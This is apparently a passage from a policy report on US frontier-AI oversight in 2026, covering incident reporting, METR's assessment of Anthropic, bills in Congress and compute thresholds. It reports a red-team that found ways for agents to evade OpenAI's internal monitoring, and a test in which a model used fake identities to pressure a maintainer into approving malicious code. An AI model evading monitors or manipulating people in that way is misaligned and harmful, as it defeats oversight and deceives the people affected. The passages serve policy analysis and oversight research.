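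Some accounts treat this as effectively a new law. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) calls reporting "mandatory" for every AI company, but notes that the administration had specified no penalties or enforcement process. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) more cautiously describes the task force as "telling" companies to report.

The directive is probably not legally binding. The executive branch can require a private company to report only if a statute gives it that power. President Biden's 2023 order cited the Defense Production Act when it required developers to report on large training runs. No such statute has come to light for the October directive. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Just Security's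 point about licensing also applies here, since officials cannot create a legal duty merely by phrasing a demand as one.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the directive. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model off the market within days, and the government is also a large customer. A developer caught hiding an incident would pay no fine under the directive, but it might lose much more than the $1 million that California can fine it.

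At the same meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of building a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's charter allows 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Officials were still building the system when Hoefer wrote on November 3. A month later, Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, still listed how companies should report incidents among the topics awaiting the task force's recommendations. Until the task force makes those recommendations, companies are instructed to report immediately without a settled definition of what to report.

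NIST, the NSA and CISA have made some progress toward a definition. On October 16, they published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. Hoefer explains that their term "control incident" covers cases where an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also defined near misses and set up channels for companies to report both.

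This is better suited to early warning than California's list, which mostly requires someone to have been hurt. It also supports the claim that voluntary arrangements adapt more quickly, although the agencies had presumably been working on the text for some time. Under these practices, companies are supposed to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Following all of them would take far more work than reporting an incident under SB 53.

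### The cryptography disclosures

The best evidence for voluntary cooperation comes from December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. No federal statute written for frontier AI required the companies to involve the government, but they say in a joint statement that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to it and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

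On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but urged industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA also told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to survive attacks by quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told these owners to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites, and suggested stronger versions of older methods as a stopgap.

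Companies acted too. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used encryption method, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The disclosures affected officials' decisions by giving them a reason to speed up a transition that Trump had already ordered. In June, he told federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the function. Speed matters for data that must stay secret for a long time because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can.

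California's reporting system might well have missed all of this. Nobody had been hurt, so the discoveries would not have counted as a critical safety incident. The models were unreleased, so no transparency report was due. A company might have mentioned the findings in its quarterly summary on internal use, but that would have gone to a state emergency office, possibly months later. This is a very good example for people who argue that fixed questions miss what matters.

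The claim that voluntary cooperation is faster has less support. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies will not publish exactly when they discovered the flaws, so "promptly" could mean two days or two months.

The flaws were also easy to disclose because they were in other people's mathematics, finding them reflected well on the models, and the companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else. But a developer that has let a foreign intelligence service copy its weights would face questions about negligence if it told the government, even though it might also get useful help. The cryptography case is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would report such a theft.

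The public announcements also had problems. The Rupture Brief noted that a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat," while the joint statement played down the immediate danger. NIST sets the civilian standards for cryptography, but its only statement, on December 3, named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the people who knew the details had to keep them secret, as he understood it, and that everyone else had to piece together hints. He feared a panicked upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and might take important systems down. These complaints about secrecy are fair, but a confidential report required by law would have been just as secret. They would count against voluntary cooperation only if the law also said when officials must tell the public.

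Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency both breaks and protects codes, so it may have a reason to keep a flaw quiet. Only people with access to classified information can answer him. A company that decides whom to tell can easily end up telling only one agency, with mixed motives. A voluntary agreement could name two recipients, just as a law could.

### Objections and replies

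Companies can refuse to take part in a voluntary system. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers do so, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Supporters reply that the largest companies have strong reasons to join, including government contracts and a say in who gets early access. So far the largest developers seem to have cooperated, but newcomers and companies with something to hide are the most likely to stay out.

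There is a less obvious cost, which is that an agency learns very little from silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has something serious to report in one quarter out of ten. If it would report 90% of such problems, then the chance that a silent company has one is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%.

If it would report only 30% of them, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%,

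which is not much better than the 10% the agency started with. In the first case, officials can reasonably leave a silent company alone and spend their time elsewhere. In the second, they can't. Of course, a legal duty would not guarantee the 90%, since companies can break laws or fail to look for problems. But it gives officials something definite to ask for ("nothing to report this quarter," signed by an executive), and a false answer would then have consequences. Voluntary programs could ask for the same statement. It would carry less weight if companies could simply decline to sign it.

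A separate problem is that the criteria are secret. Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the NSA's threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on it. The order does let developers ask whether a model is covered. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, is harsher, complaining that not even the administration seemed to know what safety standards would satisfy it. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would help developers train for the test and might show attackers what to try. But the government can do that and still publish the rule for who has to take the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes classified tests and a public threshold based on computing power or capability. That seems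 right, and defenders of the current framework have not explained why the threshold needs to be secret as well as the questions.

Critics worry most that a voluntary program can turn into licensing without any rules. Conner argues that the June export controls, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step does. In Lawfare, he listed basic questions that remained open in October, such as which models the framework covers and who has access to it. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Without these safeguards, he argues, an administration could secretly favor one company over another, or give a friendly political party early access to a model that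 its opponents cannot use.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the NSA's dealings with AI companies to a secret regulatory regime. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote that the agency disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. Such a request, if the NSA made it, may have been sensible, but neither the public nor most of Congress can find out what the agency asked for or whether a company felt free to refuse.

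Defenders of a reporting law can reasonably reply that it would not have prevented any of this, since the Commerce Department would still have its export controls and officials could still phone companies. Better information might even have made the June intervention narrower. Conner mainly objects to the government's power over releases, and Congress could limit that power while leaving reporting entirely voluntary.

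The reply is weaker against the practical objection that companies will speak less frankly with the government if they come to believe that doing so can get their model taken offline three days later. Voluntary cooperation depends on trust more than a legal duty does, so unexplained government action damages it more. Michael's reporting system could repair some of the damage if officials published in advance which facts lead to a question, which to a test, and which to an order. They could publish this without a new statute.

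## The case for government testing and inspection

Under a reporting law, officials learn what a developer noticed, understood and chose to tell them. The voluntary early-access program lets them try a model for up to 30 days, but it shows them little of what happens inside the company. People who favor direct government access want officials to test models, question staff and read internal records. Otherwise, they argue, an agency will miss the problems the company missed and will depend on reports from a company that has reasons to look good.

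### How a report can mislead

Sometimes a developer can't report an important fact because it doesn't know it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave an example in October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. They found several ways, previously unknown to OpenAI, for an agent to avoid it.

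A developer can also know a fact and report it in favorable terms. The same two researchers learned that, when their exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward). OpenAI presumably knew this, but if a form had asked whether it monitored its internal agents, "yes" would have been a defensible answer. A ban on false statements does little to prevent answers that are true but misleading.

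A developer can also leave something it knows out of a report. Nobody can say how often this happens, because a successful omission leaves no public trace.

These failures need different remedies. When the company itself does not know about a problem, more testing helps but penalties do not. People outside the company can detect favorable wording if they can compare the public text with the internal one. To find an omission, officials need the power to demand documents and talk to employees, and even then they have to know roughly what to ask for.

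### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how a company's account can differ from its records comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing AI research. A security agency would care about both questions because, if each model helps to build the next, officials have less time to prepare for what the next one can do.

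Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

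Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). It is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models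 may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Not everybody on the team agreed with these judgments. The benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

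Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A security agency would particularly want the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, since they bear on how soon the next jump might come.

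Anthropic has a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, because publishing a method for faster AI research would help foreign laboratories as well as American ones. That reason applies much less to an official who can read the evidence in confidence.

### What the August report left out

METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." Brinsa writes that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

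The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Readers of "Not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore conclude that the company was below the threshold, but they couldn't tell how close it was or that it might already be over.

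According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but unlike the company, it thought those models had plausibly crossed the warning line.

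Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, then wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive.

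Anthropic's official position also changed. In the week METR published, Anthropic stated in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, already thought on November 6 that Anthropic had met the threshold. METR's publication may have hastened the change, but so may the lawyers preparing the share sale, who had their own reasons to worry about an incomplete disclosure.

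The August episode is strong evidence against relying on what companies publish, but weaker evidence that officials need to inspect companies on site. Anthropic had already written down the more candid assessment, so a law entitling an agency to read the private version would have gotten it to officials in August without an inspection.

### What direct access adds

Some of METR's findings required more than a better document. Raw records, for instance, can change an estimated trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from public models alone could also mean that Anthropic made one jump in the spring with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also learned when each model became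 available to most employees. An agency that only watches product launches would miss a model that had been in use inside the company for months.

Interviews provided explanations that were missing from the numbers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. An official would get quite a different picture of AI's role depending on which of them they heard. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI, so the company had no settled answer to report.

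An outsider can also ask better questions than a company asks itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions, and people answer such surveys unreliably anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should ideally survey or interview employees, managers and leaders instead.

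Even honest survey answers are easy to misread. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how the estimate could be consistent with a twofold overall acceleration, even though it looks absurdly exaggerated by comparison.

She starts from the fact that models improve both through better methods and through more training compute. Call the old growth rates from these sources *m* and *c*, so that the total is *m* + *c*. If the total doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve at a rate of

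2(*m* + *c*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*,

which is 2 + *c*/*m* times the old rate. Cotra puts this at roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's own estimate is uncertain. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure to perhaps 10.

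The result depends heavily on the assumptions and does not show that the employees were right, but it shows why an agency would need somebody who can interpret such numbers. Officials given a report with only the 12 would probably be too alarmed, and with only the 2 they could miss how much of the work AI was already doing.

Governments already have more access for running tests than any other kind of access, through CAISI's agreements. But a test can be limited even when outsiders run it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days to try the model on a small number of tasks. Its assessment relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary. An evaluator in that position can notice inconsistencies, but much of what it knows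 still comes from the company.

### What it costs

METR's assessment of two related questions at one company took about 27 person-weeks. At the same intensity, covering all six companies in the White House accord throughout the year would take about 15 full-time people. That is a small number for a government, if it can find them, but they would answer only those two questions. Checking how companies guard their model weights, or whether their biological tests are adequate, would take different specialists.

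Government inspectors would also need security clearances to use the NSA's classified tests or follow up an intelligence warning. Most engineers at AI companies presumably have no clearance, so an inspector may be unable to tell them why a particular server or employee is of interest, which makes it hard for them to talk as equals.

Slow reporting is a problem even when testing does not delay a release. METR published a report on November 5 about models that Anthropic had in mid-July, 16 weeks earlier. Permanent inspectors could warn their agency much sooner because they would not have to negotiate access first or edit a public report afterward. Tests before release are different because they may delay the finished product.

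Testing can also cause harm. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Still, a government that tests dangerous models needs containment at least as good as it expects of the companies.

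METR's experience also shows how much an outside evaluator depends on a company's goodwill. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An inspector with legal powers could have insisted on the check and returned the following year regardless of the findings.

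However, employees would probably be more guarded with an inspector who has legal powers. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, but an official's notes could lead to a ban on the company's main product. A good inspection law would therefore protect employees who speak openly and limit what officials can do with a stray remark.

### Four proposals for Congress

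*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had been circulating a fourth, much weaker draft, which Politico published in October.

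| Proposal | Who would examine models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A new Commerce regulator would set up evaluations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The same | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The same, plus government evaluators inside the companies | Block a dangerous model; require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
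| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators, who would need no license | Block a model only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three bills in Congress. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies an earlier version, from July, as H.R. 9925, and Trahan has since revised it. Officials would learn a good deal about a model from evaluations without a binding standard, but a developer could not know in advance which result would lead to a block. Critics make the same complaint about the administration's secret threshold.

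The MONITOR Act would address that complaint by requiring a license. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This has some merit because the government has already stopped one release and narrowed another, and a statute could at least set the procedure. But a license tied to release would come late for the problem METR studied, because the models that were speeding up Anthropic's research were already in use inside the company, and some might never go on sale.

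The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the four that would clearly give officials the kind of access METR's team had. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give companies a reason to look for problems before an inspector does. Its power to limit the growth of capabilities would depend on measurements like METR's. If competent analysts can get results from 1.1 to 2.9 using the same benchmarks, a legal limit would lead to persistent disputes over how fast capabilities are growing. The draft would also be slow to take effect, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

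Anthropic's draft has drawn the most criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The requirement to show an imminent catastrophe seems very demanding, because AI risks are hard to measure and an agency would need conclusive evidence when it is least likely to have any. But the June export controls on Anthropic's models are a good reason to let a court review such restrictions. Congress could keep the court review and lower the burden of proof. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough."

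Any of this may take a while. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require incident reports and outside audits, which is closer to the short mandatory report than to inspection.

### Who should do the checking

Either government staff or independent assessors could carry out testing and inspection. Independent assessment already exists in a voluntary form. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It believes evaluators should be expert in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company they examine.

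METR now has better terms for reviewing Anthropic than it had before. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it made no redactions. That review relied entirely on the company's internal report. Under the new arrangement, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic has given up its veto, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly state whether it considers a redaction justified.

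Anthropic compares this with the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fails on the main point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

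Gyges wrote this in September. METR has since undercut part of this argument by publishing an unwelcome finding two weeks before the largest stock-market debut on record, when Anthropic had strong reason to want good news. The point about authority still holds, as the dropped check on computing power shows.

Replacing METR with civil servants would solve the problem of authority but only part of the problem of independence. Most people who understand frontier models work at AI companies, used to work at one, or could get a job at one. Companies can pay far more than the government does, and an official who expects to apply for a job at a developer in two years may go easy on it. Requiring officials to wait before taking such jobs would help, but it would also deter some of the best candidates. Rotating inspectors among companies would also help and would let them compare practices, provided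 they did not carry one firm's secrets to the next.

Some people worry more that officials will have too much power than that they will be too timid. A security agency that tests models for hacking ability faces the same conflict as the NSA, which has reasons both to fix security flaws and to exploit them. All three bills in Congress would reduce that conflict by putting the new regulator in the Commerce Department. But Commerce is hardly neutral, since it imposed the June export controls. An administration that can both read a company's secrets and stop its sales has a lot of leverage over that company.

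Congress could separate those powers by letting inspectors examine a company while a different official decides whether to block a release, subject to court review. This would also partly answer the objection that inspection slows releases, because inspection has to cause delay only if the company must wait for the inspectors' verdict. METR's staff, for example, read records and interviewed people for 11 weeks without approval power over any product.

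A further problem arises when one body writes the safety standard and judges whether a model meets it, because a regulator that has approved a model does not want to discover later that its test was poor. Independent assessors could reduce this problem by applying a standard they did not write and reporting where it fails. But if companies choose and pay the assessors, those known to be strict may lose customers. A government could instead assign assessors from an approved list, pay them from a common fund that companies contribute to, and require them to send their full findings to an agency and publish a redacted version. The current White House accord includes none of these measures.

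## Which developers and models should have to report

A government that uses reports, voluntary requests or inspections has to decide which companies and models they apply to. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A trigger, the rule that decides when a developer must report, can go wrong in two ways. It can leave out a model that a security agency would have wanted to hear about (a missed case), or require a report that could not have changed any agency's decision (a needless case).

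Lowering a threshold usually means fewer missed cases and more needless ones. How low it should go depends on what a company has to do once it is covered. Suppose, with an invented ratio, that a missed case does 100 times as much harm as a needless report. A reporting requirement is then worthwhile for any group of models in which the share that matters, *p*, satisfies

100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101.

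A trigger that requires only a short report would be justified if about one in 100 of the models it covered mattered for security. If the same trigger led to a license that delayed every model by a month, the benefit of covering a model that matters might be closer to five times the burden of covering one that doesn't, and more than one model in six would have to matter. A reporting requirement can therefore have a much broader trigger than a licensing requirement, as long as the agency has time to read the reports.

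### The compute threshold

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

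Besides counting chips and hours, a developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

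Take two invented models:

- 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens give 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the American line.
- 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens give 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time, trained on 40 trillion tokens, comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the reporting threshold, even though the model has twice as many parameters as the larger model above.

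The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to trigger reporting when the Commerce Department proposed regular reports in 2024. Omaar argued on the center's behalf in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that these thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects.

The usual reply is that compute is easy to measure and known early, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Bommasani and colleagues note that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that the data center operator may be able to check the figure.

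*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the United States, the EU and Britain all rely on what companies report about themselves and have no independent way to verify the figures. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) writes that developers may soon be able to spread a frontier-scale training run over many smaller sites, and recommends that governments also register large computing clusters.

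The worry about open-source projects depends on where the compute threshold is set. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, which rules out nearly all volunteers. At the same prices, a run at 10²⁵ would cost several million, which many start-ups can pay. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made roughly this argument against a proposed 10²⁵ cutoff on November 30, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he thought larger companies could absorb the expense more easily than their smaller rivals. His argument is reasonable for a 10²⁵ threshold but much weaker for one at 10²⁶.

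Small teams that adapt somebody else's large open model are harder to classify. If the law adds the original training compute to theirs, a weekend of fine-tuning could make them frontier developers. Counting only their own compute avoids this, but then nobody has to report a modification that makes an open model dangerous.

### Why the line drifts

According to Caputo (2025), compute seemed a good trigger a few years ago because companies improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Companies could also use "scaling laws" to predict roughly what a run of a given size would produce. The relationship between a run's size and its results has since weakened for several reasons.

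Training has become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate), a developer can match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model above with 6 × 10²⁵ a year later and 3 × 10²⁵ the year after that. Neither later model would have to be reported, even though both have the ability that worried legislators.

A developer can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires much of the stronger model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed them and adopted California's wording. Distillation resembles some of the methods that Pistillo and Villalobos found could keep a developer under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes these methods as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models,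 expanding a model, and using more compute when the model is run.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and math, but the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Reinforcement learning also makes it matter more whether post-training compute counts toward a threshold. Industry observers at the time put post-training at 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute. If pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and post-training was 20% of the total, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ / 0.8 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model would exceed a 10²⁶ threshold only if post-training counts,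 as it does in California.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder counting questions, such as whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or count a stretch of training twice because the run crashed and had to restart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for settling such questions consistently without encouraging companies to game the rules or discouraging them from reducing risks. Good accounting would make the compute figure more reliable, but it would not make it a better indicator of how dangerous a model is.

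Finally, a model can do better by computing for longer when someone uses it, and that has become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In September 2026 it estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year overall. At that rate, the money that buys one attempt at a problem today will buy 13 next year. An attacker could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below the threshold.

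The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Both errors get worse with time. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. California requires only an annual reassessment, and under the version of the bill that the California Assembly analyzed, the state's technology department could only advise the Legislature on which developers to cover.

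A reporting trigger could instead use a measure closer to ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so a trigger based on it would not become outdated as pretraining became more efficient. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A trigger based on loss would therefore have missed what reinforcement learning added to o1-mini.

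### How many cross the line in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of their models or datasets, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The formula above is of little use without those two numbers, so nobody outside the companies knows the exact figure.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The only other candidate in that survey was Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ and a plausible range that extended both above and below the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection included only notable models and did not count post-trained variants separately, so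 a law that treats each variant as a new model could produce many more reports.

Newer evidence suggests that the projection for 2027 may be too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. The company confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply by Vladimir Nesov adds that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed 10²⁶. EconoTimes, by contrast, associates leading models with about 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many.

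If Anthropic's figure is right, it considerably weakens the case for the 10²⁶ threshold. One of the three or four most capable developers in the world has been releasing models that advanced the frontier but may not individually have been "frontier models" under California's law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that companies might deliberately stay just below the threshold, and it now seems they could do so without giving up much.

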